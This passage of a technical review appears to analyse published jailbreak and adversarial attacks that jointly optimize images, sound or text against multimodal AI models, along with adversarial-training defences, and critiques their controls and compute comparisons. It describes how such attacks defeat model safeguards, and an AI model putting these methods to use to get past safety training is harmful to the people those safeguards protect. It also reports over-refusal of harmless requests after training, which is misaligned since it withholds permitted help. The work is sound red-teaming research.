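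JAMA used the same small token search, so more candidates would probably strengthen it too, but the text-only attack depends entirely on that search. Giving both attacks the same number of steps doesn't make the comparison fair, because each step of JAMA takes more computation. Only a comparison using equal computation could show whether the extra computation was better used on sound than on text.

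The sound-only baseline also depends on its settings. Chen and colleagues allowed changes ten times as large and reached 76.7% on Qwen2 Audio through sound alone, although their recording contained the forbidden request as speech. They also found that, at a limit of 0.005, the success rate of sound attacks fell from 84% during the search to 32% when they reran the finished attacks, for reasons they could not identify.

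### Later work, and the steps nobody varied

The study has passed peer review. Saarland University's *Two publications accepted at the Interspeech 2026* (2026) lists it under a different title. No one appears to have independently replicated it as of early December 2026.

Other recent attacks on speech models mostly change only the sound. *GRM* (2026) describes the model's response as depending on sound and text jointly, but its search changes only the sound. *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026) pairs the attacked recording with a fixed typed instruction. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, 2026) attacks only the sound in models that take three kinds of input, and recommends defences that check whether the inputs agree. These attacks can show that sound is a weak point, but not whether returning to change the text would make them stronger.

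*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) keeps the words of a spoken request fixed, varies only how the voice delivers them, and gives the rival attack the same number of queries. A future joint study could adapt this design by holding the text string fixed to measure the effect of the sound, then holding the sound fixed to measure the effect of the string.

Krishnan and colleagues tested no number of steps per block between JAMA's single step and SAMA's 1,000, which is the most important gap in their experiments. The earlier trap shows that extra steps on one block can either help an attack or lead it to a worse partial minimum, so we can't tell from the theory which number is best.

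Trying a few intermediate schedules would have taken little extra compute. To choose one token, JAMA runs the model on 32 candidate strings for each of eight requests, or 256 times. A sound step needs only eight runs, plus their gradients. Taking five sound steps before each token replacement would therefore have increased the compute per round by well under half, and it would have shown whether the text search does better after the sound has been further adjusted to the current text.

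## Did attacking images and text together beat attacking each alone?

Researchers have attacked images and text together since at least 2022, and several of their studies include a pasted attack as a control, which JAMA did not. Combined attacks usually beat attacks on one input. In the two studies where the effects of pasting and coordination can be separated, pasting alone produced half of the gain or slightly more, and coordination produced the rest. In some settings, though, the pasted attack was weaker than either its image part or its text part used alone.

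### Changes that cancel each other

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) reported an early example of such cancellation in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. They attacked ALBEF, TCL and CLIP, models that turn images and captions into embeddings for tasks such as matching pictures with text. These models don't write answers, so an attack succeeds when it causes a mistake rather than when the model complies with a forbidden request. The attacker could replace one word of the text and change each pixel value by up to 2 levels out of 255.

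One of the tasks was visual entailment, deciding whether a picture supports a sentence. In the paper's opening example, altering the image alone changed ALBEF's verdict from "entailment" to "contradiction", but adding an independently altered sentence made the attack fail.

Suppose the altered image shifts the model's embedding by a vector a, the altered text shifts it by b, and the two shifts simply add. If β is the angle between them, the length of the combined shift is given by

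‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos β

Two shifts of length 1 at an angle of 120° combine into a shift of length 1, so the second shift adds no length. At 150°, the combined length is 0.52. Zhang and colleagues measured these angles for pasted attacks and found them spread over the whole range from 0° to 180°.

Their remedy, Co-Attack, is a sequential attack. It chooses the word replacement first, because the discrete search is harder to steer, and then fits the image to the new text. Let e(x, t) be the model's embedding of image x with text t, and let D measure the difference between two embeddings. With the altered text t′ fixed, the attacker looks for the image x′ that maximizes

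D(e(x′, t′), e(x, t′)) + α D(e(x′, t′), e(x, t))

The first term rewards an image that changes the embedding after the text has been altered. The second rewards a large total shift from the original pair, so it penalizes an image that undoes the text's effect. With α = 3, most of the angles fell between 0° and 90°.

### Why adding success rates is only a rough test

Before testing Co-Attack, Zhang and colleagues compared changing one input with simply combining changes to both. The figures below are for ALBEF on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs. The model had to find the right caption for each image. In the first setting, each change targets a summary vector from the encoder for that input. In the second, both changes target the full output of the model component that combines image and text. The attack succeeds if it pushes the right caption out of the top 1, 5 or 10 results.

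| Target | Caption must leave | Text alone | Image alone | Sum | Both, pasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate summaries | Top 1 | 10.1% | 48.7% | 58.8% | 64.8% |
| Separate summaries | Top 5 | 1.7% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 50.6% |
| Separate summaries | Top 10 | 1.1% | 29.4% | 30.5% | 43.2% |
| Combined output | Top 1 | 7.7% | 60.0% | 67.7% | 65.7% |
| Combined output | Top 5 | 1.4% | 50.2% | 51.6% | 55.4% |
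| Combined output | Top 10 | 1.0% | 42.9% | 43.9% | 48.1% |

By the top-1 measure, the pasted attack beats the sum of its parts by 6 points in the first setting and falls 2 points short in the second. That shortfall depends on how success is defined, because the same attacks beat the sum by 3.8 points when the caption has to leave the top 5. The top-1 results are therefore not enough to conclude that the inputs reinforce each other in one setting and oppose each other in the other.

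Adding the two attacks' success rates double-counts images that either attack can break alone, which makes the sum too high. If the two attacks succeeded independently, at least one would break 53.9% of the images in the first top-1 comparison and 63.1% in the second, and the pasted attack's success rate is higher than that in both comparisons. But as with sound and text, two changes that fail separately can succeed together even if their effects simply add, which makes the sum too low.

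If the rates are plain counts of broken cases, a combined rate above the sum shows that some images needed both changes. At most 58.8% of the images can be broken by either change alone, so at least 6% must have needed both. These extra successes didn't require coordinating the two searches, since they came from pasted attacks, which involve no coordination.

### Did fitting the image to the text help?

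Co-Attack's own results are a better test because they include a pasted attack:

| Model and task | Image alone | Pasted | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, visual entailment | 77.3% | 70.6% | 79.3% |
| TCL, visual entailment | 72.5% | 66.5% | 76.4% |
| CLIP, finding captions on Flickr30K | 56.2% | 64.0% | 73.8% |
| ALBEF, finding captions on MSCOCO | 54.3% | 60.5% | 58.8% |

The entailment results closely fit the theory's second prediction. Pasting scored 6 to 7 points lower than changing the image alone. Co-Attack beat the image attack, but by only 2 points on ALBEF and 4 on TCL, much as joint search did in the quadratic example with negative interaction.

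Pasting already helped on CLIP, and Co-Attack added almost 10 points. The gap was wider when the attack had to push the caption out of the top 10, where Co-Attack reached 74.9% and the pasted attack 52.9%. In the last row, Co-Attack did worse than pasting. Zhang and colleagues describe Co-Attack as better than every baseline, but that isn't true of their results for finding captions on MSCOCO, a second set of captioned photographs.

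Some of the gain on CLIP may come from a better objective. CLIP ranks captions by how similar their embeddings are to the image's embedding. The pasted attack pushes the image's embedding away from its original position, in whatever direction works best. Co-Attack also pushes it away from the altered caption's embedding, which is closer to what the ranking measures. An image-only attack could do much the same by pushing the image's embedding away from the original caption's. Without a comparison to such an attack, we can't tell how much of the 10 points came from taking the altered text into account.

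Co-Attack never returns to the text after changing the image, so these results compare one sweep to pasting. We can't tell from them whether further sweeps would help.

### A universal attack with an uneven control

The alternating attack in *Align is not Enough* targets models that write answers. Wang and colleagues looked for one string and one image that would work on many harmful requests. They used 25 requests for the search and 100 others for each test, and placed no limit on the image beyond the normal range of pixel values. They scored the responses in two separate ways, by matching refusal phrases and by having GPT-4 decide whether the response carried out the request.

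When GPT-4 judged success, the alternating attack beat both text alone and the image alone on both models. On LLaVA-7B, it succeeded on 80% of test requests, compared with 75% for text alone and 46% for the image alone. On MiniGPT-v2, the figures were 85%, 77% and 66%. When success was measured by phrase matching, text alone did better than the alternating attack on LLaVA-7B, with 92% against 88%.

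The gain from adding an image looks far larger in the study's ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes. Without the image search, success on LLaVA-7B drops from 80% to 10%. But that version has only 10 tokens to work with, while the text attack that reached 75% had 20 and tested four times as many candidates per step. Adding an image improves on text by 70 points or by 5, depending on which text attack is the baseline.

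Wang and colleagues also pasted together the string from the text attack and the image from the image attack. They built both attacks on MiniGPT-v2 and tried them on five other models, where the alternating attack did better under both judges. That supports coordination, but the two attacks differed in several other ways:

| Setting | Pasted attack | Alternating attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the string | 20 | 10 |
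| Token updates | 500 | 1,000 |
| Candidate strings per update | 512 | 128 |
| Image steps | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Gradients averaged over nearby inputs | No | Yes |

The alternating attack tested half as many strings in total, so it didn't win by searching more text. But each of its image steps also averaged gradients at five nearby images, so it used about 15,000 image gradients compared with 5,000. This averaging is meant to help attacks transfer to other models, which is what the comparison measures. When Wang and colleagues built the attack on LLaVA-7B and removed the averaging from one input at a time, the success rate judged by GPT-4 fell by at most 6 points on the three models they tested. They don't report a version with the averaging removed from both inputs, which would have been the fair comparison with the pasted attack.

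The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking. For attacks moved from MiniGPT-v2 to LLaVA-13B, phrase matching gave text alone a success rate of 73% and the alternating attack 52%, while GPT-4 gave them 12% and 41%. Wang and colleagues show that a long string can hide the original request or make a model answer in another language. Such a response contains none of the listed refusals, so phrase matching counts it as a success.

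The attacks transferred very weakly to GPT-4o, a much larger closed model from OpenAI, even when the researchers first showed it question-and-answer pairs from the training set. With one, two and three pairs, the alternating attack succeeded on 2%, 2% and 4% of requests, as judged by GPT-4. Text alone succeeded on 3%, 2% and 3%, and the image alone never worked. With 100 test requests, the alternating attack and text alone never differed by more than one request. On MiniCPM-V 2.6, a small open model, the alternating attack succeeded on 88% of requests with three pairs, and text alone on 69%. The researchers suspect that attacks built on small models don't transfer to large ones, and they lacked the computing power to search on a larger model.

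### How much did pasting achieve by itself?

A cleaner comparison appears in Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *JailBound*. They first trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representations to find the boundary between inputs the model treats as safe and inputs it treats as unsafe. The attack then changes the image and a 20-token string to move a harmful request across that boundary. They ran it on one input at a time, pasted the two results together, and also ran it on both inputs jointly. These are the overall success rates:

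| Model | No attack | Text alone | Image alone | Pasted | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 73.1% | 80.4% | 82.0% | 88.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.7% | 66.2% | 54.8% | 80.4% | 91.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 57.7% | 82.1% | 74.0% | 91.4% | 97.2% |

On Qwen2.5-VL, the joint attack beat the better single attack by 25.2 points, and pasting accounts for 14.2 of those points (56%). Pasting's share was 50% on Llama-3.2 and 62% on MiniGPT-4. Without the pasted results for comparison, researchers would have credited the whole gain to coordination and made it look roughly twice as valuable as it was.

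The two halves of the pasted attack sometimes cancelled each other, which the averages don't show. Across 13 categories of request and three models, the pasted attack did worse than one of its halves in eight of 39 comparisons. For requests for legal opinions on Qwen2.5-VL, the image alone succeeded 78.0% of the time, the pasted attack 64.8% and the joint attack 87.9%. For requests about government decisions on Llama-3.2, the pasted attack succeeded 85.6% of the time, compared with 89.4% for no attack. The joint attack did at least as well as the pasted attack and both single attacks in all 39 comparisons.

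The high success rates with no attack show that the test is lenient. Llama-3.2 gave a "successful" response to 73.1% of requests without an attack, partly because the categories include financial, legal and health advice, which models often provide. An attack could therefore add at most 26.9 points on that model. The same problem affects the transfer results. Song and colleagues report 75.2% success on GPT-4o, far above the universal attack's 4%, but GPT-4o answered 31.9% of these requests with no attack. On requests about illegal activity, the attack raised the rate from 1.0% to 49.5%. They didn't report a pasted attack on GPT-4o, so we don't know how much coordination contributed to that increase.

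The paper calls JailBound's schedule alternating, but its pseudocode computes the loss once per round and derives both updates from it, so the updates as written are simultaneous. Its token search is also crude. At each position, it moves the current token's embedding a short way against the gradient and picks the nearest real token. If the move is too short, the nearest token is the current one and nothing changes. Unlike greedy coordinate gradient, JailBound never compares the true losses of candidate strings. The text-only results may therefore understate how effective text-only attacks can be.

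A second study gives a similar split. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, tried to make models give the fixed reply "I am sorry" to any image and question. Their method, Multi-Modal Adversarial Synergy, is scored by how similar the model's reply is in meaning to the target, and a score of 1 would be a perfect match. They removed one part of the method at a time on LLaVA:

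| Version | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.872 |
| Without joint optimization | 0.793 |
| Without the text change | 0.693 |
| Without the image change | 0.681 |

The average score was about 0.42 without an attack. Changing both inputs without joint optimization raised the score by 0.100 over the better single attack, and joint optimization added another 0.079. If the version without joint optimization simply combines the results of two separate searches, then combining them accounts for 56% of the gain over the better single attack.

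A reply can move closer to "I am sorry" without saying it, so these scores are not success rates. The text change is a continuous shift in the embeddings, which no user could type. Since the image and text changes are both continuous, the study avoids the problem of rounding embeddings to real tokens, which makes token search hard.

### When the image attack fails by itself

A joint attack could matter most for models with a protected image input. The undated project page *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models with a Multimodal Attack* reports tests on two such models. One is LLaVA-RC, which has an image encoder hardened against small perturbations. The other is Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, tested with an added safety filter.

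Each round takes one projected gradient step on the image, then uses greedy coordinate gradient to replace one token, scoring the candidates with the new image. Like JAMA, the attack alternates with one step per block, although the page describes it as simultaneous. In the token step, only the shortlist of replacements depends on the old image, because a single backward pass supplies the gradients for both inputs.

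On LLaVA-RC, the image attack performed poorly, and the joint attack reached the lowest average loss of the methods tested. On Gemma 3, the image attack never succeeded alone, but adding the image to a text attack cut the final loss by nearly half. The page describes the joint attack's success rate on Gemma 3 as high.

This evidence is preliminary for now. The page gives few numbers, and the size of the effect depends on the starting loss. Halving a loss of 4 raises the probability of the target opening from about 2% to 14%, while halving a loss of 1 raises it from 37% to 61%. The page also reports no pasted attack, which would have been especially useful on Gemma 3. If the failed image had also halved the loss when pasted onto the finished string, coordinating the searches would have been unnecessary. The page links to a paper and code on GitHub, but the paper doesn't appear to be on arXiv.

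### Can the gradients of two inputs conflict?

Several papers from 2026 attribute the weakness of uncoordinated attacks to conflicting gradients, but they don't all use the term in the same way. *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that change only the image. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen description of the image, and steers the search toward both that description and an image generated from it. The generated image contains details that aren't in the description, and following them can lead the search away from the description.

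Their method removes the part of the image-target gradient that opposes the text-target gradient. In the usual form of such a projection, if u is the text-target direction, v is the image-target direction and their inner product u·v is negative, the attacker replaces v with

v − (u·v / u·u) u

If u = (1, 0) and v = (−2, 1), their sum is (−1, 1), which moves away from the text target. The projection turns v into (0, 1), so the sum becomes (1, 1). Huang and colleagues report 96% success on GPT-4o and an improvement of up to 14% over earlier methods. But their method uses text only as a target and doesn't search over the user's prompt. The result is evidence that two goals can conflict within one block, but it doesn't show that changes to two blocks conflict.

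The gradients for pixels and tokens cannot oppose each other in this way, because they have no entries in common. If g is the gradient for the text's embeddings and h the gradient for the image, then a small change p to the embeddings and q to the image alter the loss by about g·p + h·q. If each change lowers the loss by itself, both together lower it too. The first term that contains both changes is pᵀRq, where R holds the mixed derivatives from the quadratic model, and it matters only when the steps are long enough. A red team that wants to detect conflict between the two inputs should therefore measure the interaction Δ or, as Zhang and colleagues did, compare the shifts the inputs cause in a shared embedding.

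Fang and colleagues' method includes a term meant to align the image and text gradients. As printed, the term is the size of the product of the two gradients, and the attack adds it to a loss that it minimizes. This would push the product towards zero, which favours small or perpendicular gradients over aligned ones. An ordinary inner product also isn't defined between a list of pixel values and a list of embedding values of a different length. The joint version did score higher, but the printed formula doesn't support gradient alignment as the explanation.

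### Is alternating more stable than updating both at once?

*JECA²* (Qian, 2026) attacks models that judge whether a photograph has been manipulated and explain their verdict. It tries to make the model call a manipulated image real and give a matching explanation. Qian writes that updating the image and the prompt's embeddings simultaneously can be unstable because each depends on the other. The attack therefore takes one step on the image, then one on the embeddings, for 100 rounds.

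The quadratic example shows how this can happen. At r = 0.9, suppose the attacker takes gradient steps 1.5 times as long as the step that would exactly minimize one block. If the errors in x and y have equal size and opposite signs, each simultaneous update makes them 1.85 times as large, while alternating updates of the same length eventually halve the error in every sweep. The difference comes from the step length, since simultaneous updates also converge here if the steps are less than about 1.05 times the exact minimizing step.

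JECA² moves each pixel value by a fixed 1 level per step and clips the total change at 8 levels out of 255. Its image can oscillate, but the changes can't keep growing as they do in the example. The main experiments don't test a simultaneous version, so they don't show that alternation was necessary. JailBound, whose update is simultaneous as printed in the paper, reached more than 91% success on all three open models it was tested on, but its task is too different from JECA²'s for a direct comparison.

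Changing only the image succeeded on 80.3% of the manipulated photographs that the model had originally caught. Changing only the prompt embeddings succeeded on 73.5%, and the full attack on 87.2%. Running the two single attacks separately, and counting a photograph as broken if either worked, would have broken at least 80.3%, and 94.8% if their successes were independent. The full attack could therefore have broken fewer photographs than the two single attacks did between them. Either the overlap between their successes or a pasted attack would show whether it did, but the main results include neither.

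The text change may have helped more with the explanations. Qian had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation supported the false verdict. JECA² averaged 4.15, while two standard image attacks averaged 2.05 and 2.31 because their explanations still mentioned signs of manipulation. These ratings cover only successful attacks, so each method's average comes from a different set of images. An attacker would also need access to the model's prompt embeddings, which ordinary users don't have.

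### A measure without a 100% ceiling

Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, tried to make a model write long answers that take a lot of resources to produce. They scored the attack by the factor by which estimated energy use rose, which, unlike a success rate, is not capped at 100%. The attack changes the image by gradient steps and builds a prompt of up to 200 words from phrases in the model's own answers. It keeps whichever image-prompt pair used the most energy.

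They attacked the image alone, the prompt alone, and both together. The fourth column below shows the expected result of attacking both if the two separate increases in energy added up.

| Model | Image alone | Prompt alone | If the increases added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 11.02× | 20.19× | 30.21× | 34.50× |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3.91× | 3.36× | 6.27× | 5.77× |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.04× | 3.21× | 5.25× | 4.13× |
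| InstructBLIP | 2.37× | 3.06× | 4.43× | 5.62× |
| MiniGPT-4 | 4.27× | 4.33× | 7.60× | 6.80× |

The combined attack made every model use 29% to 84% more energy than the stronger single attack did. Ni and colleagues attribute this to coordination between the inputs. They rule out one simple alternative, since a neutral prompt of 200 words raised energy use to at most 2.04 times the normal level. But the increase from the combined attack exceeded the sum of the two separate increases on only two of the five models, and the combined attack fell short on all five if we expect the effects to multiply. On Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the single attacks raised energy use to 3.91 and 3.36 times the normal level. Multiplying these gives 13.1, more than twice the combined result. Whether the inputs appear to reinforce each other again depends on whether we add or multiply their effects.

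The main comparison doesn't include a pasted attack, which would pair the image from the image-only attack with the prompt from the prompt-only attack. Both already existed, so running it would have taken little extra compute. The combined attack builds its prompt from answers to the altered image, so that prompt may well be tailored to the image. Comparing the combined attack with the pasted one would have measured how much the tailoring helped.

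### What each study compared

The table gives one representative result from each study that changed both inputs. Results are success rates unless another measure is named.

| Study | Schedule | Single-input result | Combined result | Pasted or sequential control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack, by Zhang and colleagues, on ALBEF (visual entailment) | Sequential, text first | Image 77.3% | 79.3% | Pasted: 70.6% |
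| Universal attack, by Wang and colleagues, on MiniGPT-v2 | Alternating, 50 image steps then 20 token steps | Text 77%, image 66% | 85% | Pasted, on other models only and with different settings |
| JailBound, by Song and colleagues, on Qwen2.5-VL | Simultaneous as written | Text 66.2%, image 54.8% | 91.4% | Pasted: 80.4% |
| *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models with a Multimodal Attack*, on Gemma 3 | Alternating, one step each | Image 0% | Described as high; loss nearly half that of text alone | None reported |
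| Multi-Modal Adversarial Synergy, by Fang and colleagues, on LLaVA | Simultaneous | Similarity: image 0.693, text 0.681 | Similarity 0.872 | Without joint optimization: 0.793 |
| JECA², by Qian, on the forensic model SIDA | Alternating, one step each | Image 80.3%, text 73.5% | 87.2% | None in the main results |
| Energy attack, by Ni and colleagues, on Qwen2.5-VL | Alternating, one step each | Energy: image 3.91×, prompt 3.36× | Energy 5.77× | None in the main results |

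## What changes when one search works against the other?

The attacks compared so far mostly used both inputs to push a model towards the same result. Other attackers set the two searches against each other. Suppose an attacker wants one string that makes a model give a chosen reply whatever image the user supplies. The attacker can't test every image, so they alternate between two searches. One changes the image until the current string fails, and the other changes the string until it works again. Finally, the attacker discards the image and keeps the string.

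*GhostPrompt*, from July 2026, describes an attack of this kind. Its objective is

min over s of the average over images x of [ max over d of L(s, x + d) ]

where L is again the negative log-probability of the chosen reply. For each image, the inner search looks for the change d that hurts the string most. The outer search looks for the string that does best against those changes.

### How the opposed search runs

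In each iteration, the attack takes one gradient step on the text, using Gumbel-Softmax mixtures of tokens. The text loss adds two terms to L. One draws the text's internal representation towards those of ordinary instructions and away from those of harmful ones, and the other rewards wording the model would have predicted. After every N text steps, the attack raises L by taking one gradient step on the image. When the run ends, the attack rounds the mixtures to real tokens.

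The paper tests the attack on four open models with photographs from two standard collections. It uses five chosen replies, from a single word to a full sentence, and counts a success when the response matches the chosen reply. The eight rival attacks include greedy coordinate gradient and two methods in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. These are the success rates for the one-word reply on one collection:

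| Model | Opposed search | Best rival | Greedy search over several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 64% | 43% | 36% |
| BLIP-2 | 60% | 42% | 31% |
| InstructBLIP | 55% | 38% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36% | 33% | 25% |

The attack also took about 70% less time than the white-box rivals. To test transfer, the researchers combined gradients from MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 and tried the resulting strings on other models. The strings did better than those of every white-box rival, and they beat the two rewriting methods on two of three benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that transfer remains limited between very different architectures and that the attack does poorly on commercial models.

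### Is it the opposition or the variety of images?

A string optimized over many images should work better on a new one, whether or not those images were chosen to be difficult. The attack in the last column of the table is meant to control for this, since it optimizes one string over several unaltered images. But it also differs from the opposed attack in its text search, using greedy coordinate gradient instead of a continuous relaxation.

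The extra loss terms account for only a small part of the gap. Removing them in the ablation lowered success on MiniGPT-4 from 62.0% to 56.1%, still about 20 points above the control. The remaining difference could come from the better text search, from having one search work against the other, or from both.

Adding photographs to the control didn't close the gap. *GhostPrompt* compares the two methods with 1 to 100 training images, and both level off with the opposed attack more than 10 points ahead. Another control, with 1,000 images, improves quickly and then levels off at a much lower success rate. The paper concludes that the gain comes from constructing difficult images, but it doesn't state which text search the 1,000-image control used. It also reports no run with random image changes of the same size and no test of different values of N. The ablations therefore make the number of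 photographs an unlikely explanation for the gap, but they don't separate the effect of opposition from the effect of the variety that altered images bring.

*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner comparison, using the reverse of this attack. The goal is one altered image that produces a chosen reply whatever the user asks. The method, CroPA, changes the image to lower the loss and changes the prompt embeddings to raise it. The control uses the same gradient search on the image and the same number of prompts, but leaves the prompts unchanged.

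On the model Flamingo, the attack's average success rate across six chosen replies was 27% with one prompt, 59% with ten, and 73% with ten that opposed the attack. Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reran the experiment in *Revisiting CroPA* and got 31%, 62% and 72%. Using ten prompts instead of one raised success by more than 30 points, and making the prompts oppose the attack added another 10 to 14. Without that opposition, going from ten prompts to a hundred helped very little.

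The image search is the same in both versions, so it can't explain the last step, but randomness still could. Luo and colleagues found that the altered prompt embeddings stayed closest to their original tokens, so the opposing search was exploring points between tokens that no written prompt can produce. Adding random noise to the embeddings would also reach such points, and neither study's main comparison includes that control.

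### Why the loss no longer has to fall

The text step lowers L and the image step raises it, so the earlier guarantee of a falling loss doesn't apply, and L can go up and down for as long as the search runs. Keeping the pair with the lowest loss, as JAMA does for sound and text, no longer makes sense either, since that loss may be low only because the string was paired with an easy image. To compare two strings, the attacker has to run a new image search against each and compare the highest losses found.

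The simplest example is f(x, y) = xy, where one search lowers f by changing x and the other raises it by changing y. The solution is (0, 0), where neither can gain by moving alone. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, use it to explain why networks trained against each other often fail to settle. With simultaneous steps of size h, x becomes x − hy and y becomes y + hx. The new squared distance from the solution is

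(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

because the cross terms cancel. The search spirals outwards for any positive h. At h = 0.1, its distance from the solution doubles about every 140 steps.

In the alternating version, the y step uses the updated x. The quantity x² + y² − hxy then stays constant, which for h below 2 confines the search to an ellipse around the solution. Starting from (1, 0) with h = 0.1, the search always stays between 0.976 and 1.026 from the solution, so it never converges. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) extends the contrast between the two versions to any number of variables.

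This function is an extreme case because it has only interaction between the blocks and no curvature within either. With enough curvature of the right sign, small steps converge. Gidel and colleagues also describe two remedies that work even for xy. The attacker can average all the points the alternating search visits, and the average approaches (0, 0). Or the attacker can take a trial step, compute the gradient there, and apply it from the original point. Each such update multiplies the squared distance from (0, 0) by 1 − h² + h⁴, so at h = 0.1 the squared distance halves about every 70 updates.

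Strings can't be averaged, but an attacker can keep old images, and a small example shows why that matters. These are the losses for three strings on two images:

| | Image A | Image B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **String 1** | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **String 2** | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **String 3** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An exact alternating search that starts with image A chooses string 1. The worst image for string 1 is B, the best string for B is 2, and the worst image for string 2 is A, so the search cycles and never tries string 3, the only one that does tolerably on both images. An attacker who kept both images and minimized the average loss would choose string 3 immediately. Setting one search against the other therefore doesn't replace optimizing over several inputs at once, which may be why CroPA needs several prompts as well as changes to them.

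The experiments show some of the instability expected from the theory. When Luo and colleagues updated the prompts as often as the image, success fell from 74% to 71%, and the search failed to converge if the prompt steps were too large. Mittal and colleagues found that overall success rose with more iterations but that results on individual tasks were unstable. They also started the image search from a perturbation that imitates a picture of the chosen reply, and report that this raised average success on BLIP-2 from 80% to 92%. They attribute the gain to min-max problems being sensitive to their starting point. But the size of the gain is uncertain because they don't compare it with the gain the same start would give the unopposed control, and because their BLIP-2 baselines for two replies are identical to the Flamingo ones.

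### Training a model against mixed attacks

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against itself, sets up the same kind of contest. The attack search looks for inputs that produce a harmful answer, and the training changes the weights so that the model refuses them. The attack search is the inner half of the problem, and if it covers both wording and embeddings, it is a mixed discrete and continuous attack.

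*MixAT* (2025) rewrites a harmful request with a randomly chosen persuasion strategy, then searches for the small shift in the rewritten request's embeddings that makes a harmful answer most likely. It optimizes only this second, continuous step. The paper compares training on these attacks with narrower kinds of training on the model Zephyr-7B, using 40 requests. The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one of the paper's test attacks succeeded.

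| Attacks used in training | Paraphrase attack | Greedy coordinate gradient | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Token strings | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Embedding shifts | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| Paraphrases and embedding shifts, separately | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| Embedding shifts on top of paraphrases | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

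Training on only token strings or only paraphrases protected the model against that kind of attack but left it vulnerable to the other. Both mixed versions did much better overall and also resisted token strings, though neither was trained on them. Whether the two changes are combined in one input matters less, since the last two rows differ by only three requests.

Opposition between the searches also matters. When the researchers generated all the attacks in advance on the original model, the share broken by at least one attack rose to 25% on Zephyr, and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. Both versions used the same kinds of attack, so the main difference is whether the attacks keep responding to the current weights. This makes the result better evidence for the effect of opposition than anything in the image experiments.

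The mixed training that made Llama 3 more robust also made it refuse more harmless requests. On 250 harmless requests written to detect excessive refusal, it complied with 98% before the training and 40% after it.

### The attack that training left out

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) tested the mixed training against a kind of attack the training had not covered. In this inpainting attack, a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, receives a harmful answer and writes prompts that could plausibly have come before it. The results below are for Llama 3 on 100 harmful requests, and Best-of-N in them is an attack that tries many random variations of a request.

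| Attacks used in training | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding shifts | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Mixed training, with token strings added | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Inpainted prompts | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Inpainted prompts with embedding shifts | 0% | 32% | 36% |

In the original evaluation of *MixAT*, the version with token strings looked very strong. At least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests for Llama 3 and 5% for Qwen2.5-14B. Hu and colleagues used inpainting and broke 77% and 75%. Their requests and judge were different, but those differences can't explain much of the increase, because no other attack in their tests broke more than 5%.

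They distinguish two errors in adversarial training. The inner search may fail to find the worst change near a given prompt, or the training prompts may miss whole regions of natural language. Embedding shifts reduce the first error and inpainted prompts reduce the second, which is consistent with the opposite weaknesses in the table. Their combined method did best, but it trained on inpainted prompts, so the 32% doesn't measure resistance to an unfamiliar attack. Greedy coordinate gradient and a rewriting attack, which it had not trained on, each succeeded on 8% of requests.

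Concentrating on the hardest training examples addresses neither gap directly. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) weight each attack in proportion to exp(L/c), where L is the training loss, which is high when the attack succeeds. If two attacks have losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight at c = 1 and 55% at c = 10. Adding these weights to one existing training method cut average attack success on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%. One variant cut average attack success to zero on Llama 3, but the model answered only 65% of simple harmless questions. The weights only change the emphasis on attacks that the training already generates, and the tests didn't include inpainting.

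For models that take images, the inner search takes more compute. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) avoids a joint search over pixels and tokens by optimizing two groups of free embeddings, one placed before the request instead of an image and one placed after it instead of a string. This makes both blocks continuous, which may be a risk, because in the Zephyr results, training on embedding shifts alone left the model open to paraphrases.

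In *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) train models on altered images and token strings together. On LLaVA, the success rate of one existing image attack fell from 36% to 4%, and that of another fell from 32% to 16%. But their threat model gives the attacker no access to the weights, so these results don't show how the trained model would fare against a new white-box attack that alternates between changing the image and changing the text.

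## How can one tell coordination from a larger search budget?

A joint attack usually has more freedom and uses more compute than an attack on one input. It can change both the tokens and the signal, and every token update has to process the image or recording as well. Either advantage can raise the success rate even if coordinating the two searches adds nothing.

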